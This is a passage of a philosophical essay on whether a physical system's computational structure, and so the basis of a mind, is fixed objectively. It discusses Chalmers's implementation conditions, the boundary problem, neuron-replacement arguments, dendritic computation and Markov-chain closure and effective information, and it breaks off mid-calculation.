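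The account still has gaps, some of which Chalmers points out. A false implementation is possible if every region records the complete previous state of all the regions. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. A system that copied a brain this way would become larger than the universe before it had covered one second of the brain's activity. Chalmers would like to exclude even this case, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he does not say exactly how. The philosopher Curtis Brown suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very like the ones they were meant to avoid. If he is right, a claim about a brain's structure should include the brain's inputs, which is not very difficult to do.

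The demand for separate regions may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory can move an item between physical locations while the program runs, so a component of the program may have no fixed region. But if we dropped the demand and let a component be any pattern spread over the whole system, we could define the left and right cells by an arbitrary table over the states of the clock and dial, and the rock would qualify again.

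These conditions answer Searle's claim that his wall runs WordStar, because the wall almost certainly lacks the right causal organisation. Whether a system implements a given automaton is therefore an objective matter, but a system can implement more than one. Chalmers acknowledges that every system implements an automaton with a single state, most implement one with two states, and a brain implements many, depending on which part of it we consider and in how much detail. He is content for us to choose among the true descriptions according to our purposes.

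That does not settle which structure a pain consists in. Chalmers suggests assigning minds to pairs of a system and an automaton it implements, so that a single computer running two sufficiently advanced programs would have two minds. This still doesn't favour any level, because neurons and molecules both occupy separate regions and there are counterfactual truths about both.

### Matching elements, states and rules

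Fekete and colleagues build on Chalmers's work and adapt the notion of implementation to systems that constantly interact with their surroundings. On their definition, a physical system implements a formal model if:

1. each element of the model corresponds to exactly one element of the system, and the reverse;
2. each state of a formal element corresponds to exactly one state of its physical counterpart, and the reverse;
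3. given these two correspondences, the transition rules match, including the rules for situations that never arise.

The second condition requires states to match one-to-one, which looks stricter than the mapping for the switch, where many physical conditions of the brass mapped to ON. The two are compatible if we first sort the brass's physical conditions into "closed" and "open" and treat each class as one physical state, but this requires choosing the grain before applying the definition.

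The description of the system has three components. The *internal state* is the condition of the elements. *Inputs* are disturbances from outside, including random noise and signals from the sense organs. *Parameters* are features of the system, or of its immediate surroundings, that appear in the rules. The internal state, the parameters and the input must together determine the next internal state.

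A *trajectory* is a sequence of states over time, and a system's trajectory space is the set of all trajectories it could follow. To establish which structure a system implements, we have to consider the whole space, covering every possible input and starting state. Two systems with different trajectory spaces implement different dynamics, even if they follow the same trajectory on one occasion.

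"Every possible" needs a limit, though. A neuron's voltage stays within bounds, and some combinations of states in different neurons cannot occur. A loud enough sound destroys the ear, after which the equations for hearing no longer apply. Fekete and colleagues therefore count only *admissible* inputs and starting states. They call the full set of constraints, including those on the environment, the *normal conditions* of the implementation. For the pull-cord switch, normal conditions include a temperature below the melting point of brass.

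It would be easy to save a mapping by choosing normal conditions to suit it. If we declared the exact weather of those four minutes to be the rock's normal condition, its transitions would count as reliable. We therefore need an independent basis for deciding what is normal. Physical limits, such as the range of voltages a cell can survive, are a reasonable basis, but it is less clear what should count as normal for people.

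Fekete and colleagues discuss a gymnasium full of people who each play the part of a neuron or a synapse, and who together carry on a conversation in Chinese. They deny that the group implements the network, because nothing forces a person to act in the prescribed way every time. By that standard, an attendant who works a lamp by hand does not implement the switch either, since he might walk off. But neurons are unreliable too, and Fekete and colleagues treat noise in neurons as an input. One could also treat a participant's whims as noise, or make the participants' willingness to play along a normal condition. They give no reason for treating the two cases differently.

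### Input, element or background

A system's structure also depends on how we classify the things that affect it. If we count both cells in the two-cell example as elements, the structure has four states, two of which alternate. If we count the right cell as an input to the left one, the structure is a single cell that copies whatever it receives. If we treat the right cell as background fixed at 0, the left cell goes to 0 and stays there. Each description is true of the left cell, though the third is true only while the right cell is at 0.

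Philosophers have long asked whether a brain kept alive in a vat could have the experiences of an ordinary person if a computer fed its nerves the right signals. Fekete and colleagues use this case to ask whether the body is part of the system or only supplies its normal conditions. In some stages of sleep, a brain maintains its activity with almost no external stimulation. If an isolated brain could do the same in a suitable bath, the body would only supply normal conditions. But if the bath had to respond to the brain, for example by releasing a hormone whenever certain neurons fired, it would be an artificial body, and a model of the brain's dynamics would need equations for it.

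They point out that brain tissue in a vat shows very impoverished activity, which suggests that a few well-chosen chemicals are not enough. This is only weak evidence that the body belongs in the equations, because the tissue has also lost most of its connections to the rest of the brain, and that alone might explain its limited activity.

Their second example is a swarm of bees. Suppose each bee's brain follows the same rules whether or not other bees are around. The other bees are then inputs, and the trajectory space of a single brain already includes every response to them, so a collective mind would explain nothing more. A hive mind would require the presence of the swarm to change the rules, for instance through a pheromone that switches each brain into another mode of operation, though such a change would not prove that a hive mind exists.

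We could test this, at least in a thought experiment. To remove the pheromone's influence, we would disable a bee's pheromone glands and receptors and release it among the others. To remove only the exchange with its companions, we would replace them with holograms of recorded dances, which look the same but don't react to the bee.

The classification can also depend on the length of time we consider. During a conversation, another person's words are inputs, but over several years they also change the connections in the listener's brain, which are parameters. Fekete and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their framework may overlook these longer-term changes in the brain's parameters.

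Chalmers moves the boundary in a similar way, from the eye to inside the skull, when he considers someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed. He says we can count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input, even if it seldom occurs. This answers the objection that such a person receives no inputs and so cannot have the structure of a mind.

### The boundary problem

So far the boundary has been part of the description. If experience depends on structure, there must also be a fact about where the experiencing system ends. Fekete and colleagues call the difficulty of finding it the *boundary problem*, and they divide it into three parts. Suppose that a theory measures how conscious a system is, and that an ordinary brain scores highly. Some smaller groups of its neurons will also score highly, as will the brain together with irrelevant additions, such as a wristwatch, and a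 crowd of people taken as one system.

Edelman and Fekete point out that *N* elements have 2^*N* possible subsets, so even twenty elements give more than a million candidates. They add that it is not enough to say that a brain interacts only weakly with the rest of the world. Theories that don't rely on computation can also face the boundary problem. *Don't forget the boundary problem! (2023)*, for example, looks for a solution in the topology of electromagnetic fields.

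One could adopt a rule that no conscious being has conscious parts. Putnam proposed such a rule in the 1960s, but *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) describes his version as almost unmotivated. Giulio Tononi's rule, which is part of his integrated information theory, is better motivated. Fekete and colleagues instead use their test for systemic properties, which compares a property's value φ in the whole system with its values in the parts when they run separately.

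Let θ stand for the values of the parameters of a system *S*, *s* for a group of its elements and *s̄* for the rest. Then *s* is a *proper part* of *S* if, when the two sides run with every term that links them set to zero,

*φ(s, θ) + φ(s̄, θ) ≠ φ(S, θ)*.

If this holds for every way of dividing the system, the property is *conjoint*. The whole may score more or less than the two sides together, or the comparison may vary between divisions. A systemic property also requires that *S* not be a proper part of anything larger.

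In the two-cell example, let φ be the base-2 logarithm, in bits, of the number of different states the system can reach in one step from all its possible starting states. The two cells together have four starting states, which lead to four different states, so φ is 2 bits. The left cell's rule is to copy the right cell's value. Cutting the link sets that term to zero, so the left cell's next value is always 0. One possible outcome gives 0 bits, and the same is true of the right cell. Since 0 + 0 is not 2, both cells are proper parts, and because two cells can be divided in only one way, the property is conjoint.

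If we add a third cell that keeps its own value, the three cells have eight starting states and eight outcomes, or 3 bits. This equals the sum of the original pair's 2 bits and the third cell's 1 bit, so the pair is not a proper part of the trio. If nothing else exists, the property is systemic for the pair, and the boundary falls around the two cells that exchange values. Two such pairs side by side have 4 bits together and 2 each, so they do not form a larger system either.

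This φ has nothing to do with consciousness, and testing real brains for a property related to consciousness would be much harder. If doctors could switch off a patient's cerebellum harmlessly and the property stayed the same, they could conclude that the cerebellum does not contribute to it. Switching off the brain stem would be catastrophic, but that might be because the brain stem is part of the system that has the experience, or only because it maintains the normal conditions for the rest of the brain. We cannot tell which from the test unless we already know what counts as background.

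### The elements come first

The test also starts from a given division of the system into elements, and a different division can reverse the result. Two other variables, *u* and *v*, can describe the same two cells, where *u* is 1 if the cells have different values and 0 if they have the same value, and *v* is the value of the left cell. Together, *u* and *v* determine the values of both cells, so this description leaves nothing out.

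Because the cells only swap values, *u* never changes, and *v* flips at each step if *u* is 1 and stays the same if *u* is 0. If the link between *u* and *v* is cut, *u* keeps its value, which gives 1 bit. With the influence of *u* set to zero, *v* also keeps its value, which gives another bit. The sum is 2 bits, the same as the score of the whole. Neither variable is a proper part, so the property is no longer conjoint, although nothing physical has changed.

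Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would exclude this description, because *u* is a relation between the cells and has no region of its own. That is a good reason to prefer the cells. But the requirement doesn't help us choose a level, since neurons and molecules both satisfy it. It also doesn't exclude a coarser description that treats the two cells as a single element with four states, which leaves nothing to divide.

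Fekete and colleagues acknowledge starting from a set of distinct units. They write that a systemic property inherits whatever independence from observers the underlying dynamics has. They also say it is unclear whether any level of detail is sufficient for modelling a brain. Ma and Kanai think that experiments can constrain the choice of units, because a proposed division has to predict the effects of intervening on its parts. This would eliminate many bad divisions. But divisions into neurons and into molecules can both pass this test, since a physiologist who stimulates single neurons will find regular effects on other neurons, and a biochemist who blocks one kind of molecule will find regular effects on other molecules.

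## How fine the description must be in space and time

Someone might also look for the structure of a mind at levels other than neurons and molecules. The table lists the main candidate levels in a nervous system, with rough textbook figures for the size of their units and how long typical events last.

| Level | Typical size | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| **Ion channel**, a protein pore that lets charged atoms through a cell's membrane | 10 nanometres | Stays open for about a millisecond |
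| **Synapse**, a junction where one neuron passes signals to another | 1 micrometre | 1 to 100 milliseconds |
| **Dendritic compartment**, a stretch of one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals | 10 to 100 micrometres | 1 to 100 milliseconds |
| **Neuron** | Cell body of 10 to 20 micrometres, with branches that reach much further | 1 millisecond for an impulse, tens of milliseconds for slower voltage changes |
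| **Population** of neurons | 0.1 to 10 millimetres | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| **Whole-brain rhythm** | 10 centimetres or more | 0.1 to 1 second per cycle |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand synapses per neuron, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Modellers describe neurons at several levels of detail. The simplest models treat each neuron as a point, while others divide it into as many as thousands of compartments, so that the voltage in one can influence the next. The finest simulations follow the individual atoms of an ion channel. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls it currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. This is a good practical reason to use a coarser model, but it doesn't show which level matters to the person whose brain is being modelled.

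The time resolution has to be chosen separately from the spatial resolution. Small things are usually fast, but some molecular processes are slower than the firing of the cell that contains them. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* gives the example of protein kinase A, an enzyme that gradually accumulates evidence about the activity of a cell and its neighbours, then triggers a sudden change in the network. A description could include this enzyme and still leave out single impulses. Too coarse a time resolution can also hide large events. If we sampled a rhythm of ten cycles per second once every tenth of a second, we would measure it at the same point in each cycle and see no change.

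### Fine enough to fix behaviour

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives a well-known rule for choosing the grain, the *principle of organizational invariance*. According to this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation "at a fine enough grain" has experiences of exactly the same kind. A functional organisation, like that of Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata, consists of components that affect one another, together with inputs and outputs. The two systems must be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a sleeping person would have the same experiences as a functionally identical person who is awake.

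Chalmers counts a description as fine enough if it determines what the system is able and disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser level might be too.

Chalmers argues for the principle by imagining that someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to signals just as the neuron did. Suppose that the silicon system at the end of the series had no experiences. Then experience either vanishes abruptly when one particular neuron is replaced, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe, or fades along the way. If it fades, someone halfway through the series could be at a basketball game, complaining about the noise and admiring the bright red uniforms, while he hears only a distant rumble and sees a tepid pink. He would reason as well as ever but be wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this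 so implausible that he concludes the silicon system probably does have experiences.

A second version deals with the possibility that the silicon system has different experiences, for example seeing blue where a person sees red. The surgeons install a silicon circuit that does the same job as the neural circuit beside it, with a switch between the two. By flipping the switch, they could make the person's experience alternate between red and blue, and he would never notice, however closely he paid attention.

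Searle imagines that the patient notices his sight failing and wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would be a new mental state, and that a system whose organisation has not changed has no process that could constitute it.

Chalmers uses neurons as an illustration and says that his arguments generalise, so they don't favour neurons over other components. The choice of grain depends on the "fine enough" clause, which excludes descriptions that are too coarse but allows every description finer than one that passes. If the states of a woman's neurons determine what she would do, so do the states of her molecules, because the molecules determine what the neurons do. The principle is also safer at the molecular level, since fewer pairs of systems have the same organisation there, so it makes fewer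 claims.

Taking the coarsest description that passes would not be enough, because Chalmers's clause mentions only behaviour, and the coarsest description that fixes behaviour is much too coarse. We could merge any two states of a brain that would lead to the same behaviour whatever happened next, and treat the whole brain as one component with an enormous number of states. This would fix every behavioural disposition but leave out how the brain produces any of them. Chalmers's two machines that print 0 would then have the same structure, although only one of them checks for primes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the critical level for consciousness as the coarsest level that still retains the structure relevant to consciousness. This definition states what we are looking for, but it is harder to check than a condition on behaviour,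 because we would already have to know which structure is relevant.

Behaviour can also be described more or less finely. Suppose a woman presses a button when she sees a red light. We can record only that she pressed it, or that she pressed it after 312 milliseconds, or the force of her finger at every moment. The average firing rate of each of her neurons might determine the first record but not the second. To determine the third, which includes every tremor, we may need to know what single ion channels are doing. So the observer must again make a choice, this time about which record counts as her behaviour.

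Chalmers's thought experiments suggest a partial answer, because they depend on what a person can notice and judge. We could describe behaviour just finely enough to distinguish all the judgements that person could express about their experience. This would exclude the tremors. However, people can often tell two shades apart side by side but fail to say afterwards which they saw, so the number of distinctions we find will still depend on how we ask.

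### What a substitute neuron would have to do

The chip in the thought experiment must have the same inputs and outputs as the neuron it replaces. Fekete and Edelman argue in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* that this requires far more than it seems to.

The position of each synapse matters because a signal that arrives at the tip of a branch usually reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that arrives close by. The neuron's own impulses also take different times to reach different targets. The chip must therefore reproduce the delay and strength of every connection. Many neurons also reabsorb the chemical transmitter they release, so a chip that released transmitter without reabsorbing it would stimulate the next cell for too long.

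Some neurons share *gap junctions*, channels that join the insides of two cells and let electric current and small molecules through. A neighbour on the other side of a gap junction responds to the neuron's continuous voltage, so a chip that only sent impulses would not be enough. Neurons also interact with *glia*, brain cells that do not fire impulses but absorb transmitter, regulate the ions around neurons and exchange chemical signals with them. The chip would have to take part in these interactions too.

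Fekete and Edelman conclude that an adequate substitute would come close to being a cell. They then ask why detail should matter down to one level and not below it. Someone who includes reuptake because it changes how long a signal lasts has the same reason to include the proteins that carry it out, since their number and condition change how long reuptake takes.

Some of these demands disappear as the replacement proceeds. In Chalmers's version, a chip needs equipment for handling chemicals only where it borders on living tissue. After replacing two neighbouring neurons, the surgeons can connect the chips directly, which leaves no transmitter between them to reabsorb. If glia contribute to the brain's functioning, Chalmers counts them as components and has the surgeons replace them too. The chips would still have to reproduce the effects of the chemical processes. If slow reuptake prolongs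 a signal by 20 milliseconds, the direct connection must do the same, but a number stored in the chip can set that duration. The substitute could differ chemically from a cell, but it would have to track many of the same quantities.

Even if no chip could do this, the principle of organizational invariance might still be true. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is a conditional: if a system has the same organisation, it has the same experiences. That could be true even if only neurons, glia and the like can have that organisation. Chalmers makes the same point about the suggestion that no computer can reproduce what a neuron does. But if no chip could have the organisation, the principle would not help to show that a silicon creature could feel pain.

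A defender of replacement can also say that a substitute need only preserve the details that make a difference. This is sensible, but the defender must specify what those details make a difference to. If it is behaviour, the requirement is the same as Chalmers's clause and has the same weaknesses. If it is experience, we would have to know already which details affect experience. The most useful choice is probably the activity of the other components, because we can measure it. But then we have to choose the components first, and a detail that doesn't affect other neurons may have a large effect on other molecules in the same cell.

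### Levels that absorb variation

In some systems, details below a certain level don't matter, and the system's own physics explains why. In one common family of 5-volt logic chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1, while outputs stay below 0.4 volts or above 2.4. If electrical noise pushes a 0 up to 0.7 volts, the next chip still treats it as a 0 and keeps its own output within the stricter limits, so small variations don't accumulate from chip to chip. The exact voltage within each range therefore makes no difference to the computation, regardless of who describes the chip.

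This answers Fekete and Edelman's question for logic chips, but it is less clear that it does for brains. A nerve impulse is similar in that the fibre restores it to full height as it travels, so small differences in the voltage that triggered it do not reach the far end. But the timing of the impulse can vary continuously, and when a neuron is very close to firing, the opening of a few channels can determine whether it fires.

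Chalmers gives a reason to think that much of the molecular detail does not matter. The positions of molecules in a brain change all the time, and evolution has presumably made the working of neurons robust against these changes. If experience depended on such details, our experiences might be shifting constantly without our noticing, which he finds as hard to accept as the effect of the switch. This is a strong argument against including details that vary without affecting how neurons work. It does not exclude the molecular level as a whole, because other molecular changes, such as those caused by local anaesthetics, do affect how neurons work. The argument also concerns only changes that a person ought to notice, so molecular details could still make very slight differences to experience.

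A neuron works like a circuit component only if a few of its interactions capture everything relevant to the ability we want to explain. In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who called this *encapsulation* and warned that a conspicuous membrane around each cell does not guarantee it. The parts of a radio, such as the tuner and the amplifier, are encapsulated because engineers made them that way. Chirimuuta also quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that cells process information in the course of maintaining themselves. If he is right, we cannot neatly separate the activities involved in thinking from those that only keep the cell alive.

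Herbert Simon argued in the 1960s that evolved systems should have fairly independent levels. He thought complex organisms could only have evolved from simpler units that were already stable on their own, just as a watchmaker is much more likely to finish a watch if he first assembles stable sub-units. William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich reply that evolution constantly reuses old parts for new purposes, which leaves connections running in all directions between levels. Both accounts are plausible as history, but we can't work out from either how much fine detail can vary without affecting what a living neuron does, so that has to be measured.

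### Computation inside a neuron

Measurements of single neurons have made it hard to defend the simplest picture of them, in which a cell adds up its inputs and fires if the total is large enough. The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru collected this evidence in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025). Dendrites contain channels that amplify signals locally, and a branch can produce its own impulse, which may travel towards the cell body or away from it. Branches can also detect the order in which signals arrive. Some neurons never fire impulses and instead transmit a continuously varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than impulses do.

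The branch a synapse is on can affect whether the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron has synapses *a* and *b* on one branch and *c* and *d* on another. A branch produces a local impulse only if both its synapses are active, and the neuron fires if either branch produces one. So *a* and *b* together make the neuron fire, as do *c* and *d*, but *a* and *c* do not, and neither do *b* and *d*.

No neuron that merely adds up its inputs can do this. Let *w* stand for the strength of each synapse and *θ* for the total needed to fire. The two pairs that succeed require

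*w_a + w_b ≥ θ* and *w_c + w_d ≥ θ*,

so the four strengths together come to at least 2*θ*. The two pairs that fail require

*w_a + w_c < θ* and *w_b + w_d < θ*,

so the same four strengths come to less than 2*θ*, which is a contradiction.

We can correct the description by treating the branches as separate components, or by keeping the neuron as one component and giving it a more complicated rule: fire if *a* and *b* are active, or if *c* and *d* are. If the neuron is sensitive to the order of signals, it needs more states than "firing" and "silent", but it can still be a single component. Evidence of computation in dendrites therefore shows that the adding-up model is too crude, but not that the neuron is the wrong unit.

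Both corrections predict the same firing, so Chalmers's clause does not help us choose between them. But they are different formal structures, with different numbers of components, and if experience depends on structure, the choice could matter. A chip that follows the complicated rule without having any branches would match the neuron under one description but not the other.

Electric fields are harder to include. Milinkovic and Aru point out that the joint activity of many neurons creates fields that make nearby cells more or less likely to fire, even when no synapse connects them. A list of neurons and their synapses omits this influence. We could add the field as another component, or divide the tissue into small volumes and give each a voltage. Objections to treating the neuron as the basic unit may therefore have limited consequences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025)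 suggests that we can read them as constraints on which algorithms could give rise to consciousness, rather than as objections to digital consciousness in general.

### Do brains have separate levels at all?

Milinkovic and Aru draw the stronger conclusion that there is "no single privileged scale" for consciousness, because computations at one scale in the brain cannot be separated from those at other scales. In a digital computer, a fixed set of instructions separates the program from the circuits, so the program can run on different hardware. In their own account of the theory, published in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they argue that brains have no such boundary. They say that processes from ion channels to whole-brain activity shape one another, and that changing what looks like implementation changes the computation.

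They explain this by the brain's need to save energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which they think is too little to keep its levels independent, so it uses the same processes at several scales. This explanation has some merit, since a logic chip uses energy to drive each output back to a clean 0 or 1. But nerve fibres also use energy to restore their impulses, so brains evidently have enough for some insulation between levels. The energy argument is a reason to expect entangled scales, but it doesn't establish how entangled they are.

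Milinkovic and his colleagues found more direct evidence in recordings of brain activity. They estimated how strongly the behaviour of a summary with fewer variables depends on the detailed activity. This dependence was higher in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, and higher in waking and the first stage of sleep than in deep sleep. Under ketamine, however, it stayed the same or increased in some cases.

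The results fit the idea that consciousness involves several scales at once, but the dependence was also lower in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. If consciousness consisted in this integration of scales, we would expect the dependence to be high then. The "scales" here are also summaries with more or fewer variables, not physical levels ranging from ion channels to the whole brain. The measurements could therefore show that a summary of brain activity is incomplete without showing that the missing detail lies inside neurons.

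*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not fully established why inseparable scales should be part of what consciousness is, when they could be just a feature of how brains produce it. Milinkovic and Aru themselves regard the integration of scales as at most necessary for consciousness, and they leave open whether engineers could build such integration into something that isn't alive.

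Suppose they are right that processes at different scales influence each other. A rhythm across the whole brain can make a particular channel more likely to open, and the opening of many channels sustains the rhythm. But the rhythm consists of voltages and currents, so a complete description of the channels and the voltages and ions around them already includes it. Chandaria and colleagues make the general point that finer descriptions can determine coarser ones even when the processes they describe affect each other. They therefore assign a theory involving several scales to the finest level any part of it requires.

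On this view, if the scales are inseparable, understanding whole-brain activity, and perhaps the activity of neurons, requires finer detail. A single level could still be sufficient. Even if every process in Milinkovic and Aru's account matters, a description fine enough to include ion channels and electric fields would leave nothing out.

Milinkovic and Aru could reply that a description can contain a structure even if the structure does not lie at that description's level. If experience depends on how the rhythm and the channels constrain each other, the relevant structure includes both, and placing it at the level of channels is only a convention. Chandaria and colleagues concede that their single ranking of levels is an idealisation and that a branching arrangement would represent such theories more accurately. A structure that spans several levels could still be a fact about the brain,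 independent of any observer. But Milinkovic and Aru would then have to say which relations between scales belong to the structure, because a brain has many such relations and probably only some of them matter to what a person feels.

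## Testing a candidate level by grouping states and time steps

Another way to look for the right level is to start from a detailed description of a system, group some of its states, and check whether the groups follow rules of their own. The check uses only the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so it doesn't require deciding first whether neurons or molecules matter.

A marble sits in a tray that someone shakes at regular intervals. The tray has three shallow hollows, A, B and C, and a deep one, D. If the marble is in A, B or C, the next shake leaves it in any of those three with probability 1/3 each, including the one it was already in. It never moves from them to D, and a marble in D never leaves. This is a *Markov chain*, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

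We can group four states in 15 ways, including keeping them all separate and putting them all together. Jansma and Hoel (2025) point out in *Engineering Emergence* that eight states already have 4,140 groupings. Most of them are useless, much as it would be useless to describe a computer by averaging over random sets of its transistors.

### Closure

A description is *closed* if it predicts its own next state as well as the finer description could. For a Markov chain, this is true from any starting point if all the members of a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Write *P(z | x)* for the probability that state *x* leads to state *z*. Then for any two states *x* and *y* in the same group, and for every group *H*,

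*Σ P(z | x) = Σ P(z | y)*, with both sums over the states *z* in *H*.

Mathematicians call such a grouping *lumpable*, and the classic treatment is John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). The pull-cord switch had to meet a similar condition to implement a two-state structure, but its transitions were deterministic rather than probabilistic.

The grouping {A,B,C},{D} passes. From A, B or C, the marble stays within {A,B,C} with probability 1. The group {D} has only one member, so there are no probabilities to compare within it.

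The grouping {A,B},{C,D} fails because a marble in C stays within {C,D} with probability 1/3, while a marble in D stays there with probability 1. Suppose, for illustration, that we know only that the marble is in {C,D}, with C and D equally likely. The probability that it stays in {C,D} after a shake is 2/3. If it stays, D becomes more likely than C, so the probability for the next shake rises to 5/6, and if it stays again, to 14/15. The correct prediction changes even though the grouped state is the same each time, so the grouped state leaves out information needed to predict its future.

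Closure eliminates nine of the 15 groupings. The five groupings that leave D on its own all pass, including the one that keeps all four states separate. The only other grouping that passes puts all the states into one group, and it passes because the marble is certain to stay in that group. The finest and coarsest groupings pass in every Markov chain, so closure alone can never single out one description of a system with more than one state.

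If each time step is one pull, the pull-cord switch has three closed descriptions: the four positions of the wheel, the two states of the contact, and a single state for the whole switch. Grouping the first position with the second and the third with the fourth gives a description that is not closed, because a pull from the first position leads to the same group, while a pull from the second leads to the other group. Requiring closure therefore rules out this grouping, but it does not resolve the conflict between the two-state and four-state structures.

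### Which closed levels perform different computations?

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, try to extend the idea of closure by asking what a closed level computes. They start from computer programs, whose results don't depend on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing, and ask when something similar is true of systems nobody designed.

They define three kinds of closure. A grouped description has *informational closure* if the fine description adds nothing to a prediction of the grouped one. If *X* is the fine process and *Z* the grouped one, this means that

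*I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)*,

where *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Causal closure* means, in the plain paraphrase of the review *Emergence* (2025), that one can control the system at the coarse level without knowing anything about the finer one. Rosas and colleagues prove that these two conditions are equivalent, although they warn that the guarantee about control holds only if the fine description leaves nothing relevant out.

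A grouped description is *computationally closed* if its causal states are groupings of the causal states of the fine description. A process's *causal states* are classes of possible histories, where two histories belong to the same class if they lead to the same predictions. Together with the transitions between them, these states make up the simplest machine that could produce the process.

In the tray example, A, B and C all lead to the same predictions, so they form one causal state and D forms the other. The machine for the fine description therefore has only two states, although it also outputs a random letter at each step while the marble is among the shallow hollows. All five closed descriptions that leave D on its own have the same two causal states, and the description with a single group has one. The six levels reduce to two computations, one of them trivial. This illustration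 is ours, but it follows Rosas and colleagues' rule that levels with the same machine perform the same computation, even if they look different.

So we don't have to choose between the fine and grouped levels for the tray, but we can't simplify the switch in this way. The wheel's four positions lead to four different sequences of positions, so its machine has four states, while the contact's machine has two. Both levels are computationally closed and neither is trivial. Rosas and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since they want to map all the software-like levels in a system. They arrange the machines in a lattice, from the machine of the finest description to a machine with one state. But a functionalist wants to know which structure a pain consists in, and the lattice only provides another list of candidates.

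Computational closure doesn't guarantee informational closure. Suppose a device displays the result of a fair coin toss at every step, but makes each toss one step early and stores the result in a hidden register. Someone who sees only the display sees a series of fair tosses, and the machine for such a series has one state. The states of any machine can be grouped into a single state, so the display is computationally closed. It isn't informationally closed, because reading the register reveals the next toss. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure when each grouped state depends only on the present fine state, but not the reverse. A level that runs by its own rules therefore needs informational closure. Ma and Kanai mention a non-trivial form of it among the further conditions that a theory of consciousness might impose.

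The result of the test can also depend on which starting states we admit. A marble that doesn't start in D never gets there. If we exclude D as a starting state, "{C,D}" means C, and the grouping {A,B},{C,D} works perfectly, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 at every step. Mathematicians call a grouping *weakly lumpable* if it works only for certain starting conditions and *strongly lumpable* if it works for all of them. Rosas and colleagues show that strong lumpability of the causal states guarantees informational closure, while weak lumpability may yield only computational closure. Accepting weak lumpability would also let someone rescue a bad grouping by declaring the states that break it abnormal, a move familiar from Putnam's rock.

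### Effective information

The closure test is pass or fail, so it doesn't rank the levels that pass. In 2013, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a score that does, called *effective information*. It measures, in bits, how much a system's present state determines its next state. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its states with equal probability, run it for one step, and compute the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows. Because we set the state by intervention, the score doesn't depend on which states the system visits most.

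Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, applies the measure to a chain with exactly the transition probabilities of the marble in the tray. For the fine description, the calculation is as follows:

1. We put the marble in each hollow with a probability of 1/4. After a shake, the probability of finding it in A is 3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, since it could have come from A, B or C. The same goes for B and C, and D also has a probability of 1/4. Four equally likely outcomes amount to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty.
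2. If we know that we put it in A, B or C, three outcomes remain equally likely, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If we know that we put it in D, no uncertainty remains. The average is 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.
3. Knowing where we put the marble therefore removes 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits of uncertainty.

For the grouping {A,B,C},{D}, we put the marble in each group with probability 1/2. The marble always stays in that group, so knowing where it starts removes the one bit of uncertainty about which group it will be in next, and the effective information is 1 bit. No other grouping of the four states has as much effective information.

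The grouped description scores higher although it contains less detail. Hoel calls this *causal emergence* and explains it by comparing it to error-correcting codes. Suppose we wanted to send twelve binary digits by setting the state of the chain. With four separate states we could send two digits per step and finish in six steps, but the receiver would make many mistakes, because A, B and C have the same effects. With two groups we would send one digit per step and need twelve steps, but the message would arrive without errors.

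Hoel also writes the score as a product of two terms:

*effective information = effectiveness × log₂ n*,

where *n* is the number of states. *Effectiveness* runs from 0 to 1, and it is highest if every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. Both randomness and convergence lower it. The fine description of the tray has an effectiveness of 0.41 and a size of 2 bits, while the grouped description has an effectiveness of 1 and a size of 1 bit. Grouping halves the size but more than doubles the effectiveness. Randomness isn't necessary for this. In a network of six logic gates that Hoel describes, nothing happens by chance, but many states lead to the same next state. The fine description scores 2.43 bits and the best coarse one scores 3.

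In his blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to Hoel's theory, which he took to mean that scientific reductionism is false. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the objections rested on a misunderstanding. He accepts that the finest description determines the coarser ones, but claims that a coarse description can still contain stronger causal relationships. Whether that is a discovery about the system depends a good deal on how we calculate the score.

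### Where the extra bits come from

In the fine test of the tray, we put the marble in D a quarter of the time, but in the grouped test we put it there half the time. Hoel defines setting the system to a group as an average over setting it to each member, so we divide the other half equally among A, B and C, which each get a weight of 1/6.

We can apply those weights to the fine description. After a shake, the marble is in A, B or C with a probability of 1/6 each and in D with a probability of 1/2. The uncertainty is

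*3 × 1/6 × log₂ 6 + 1/2 × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.79 bits*.

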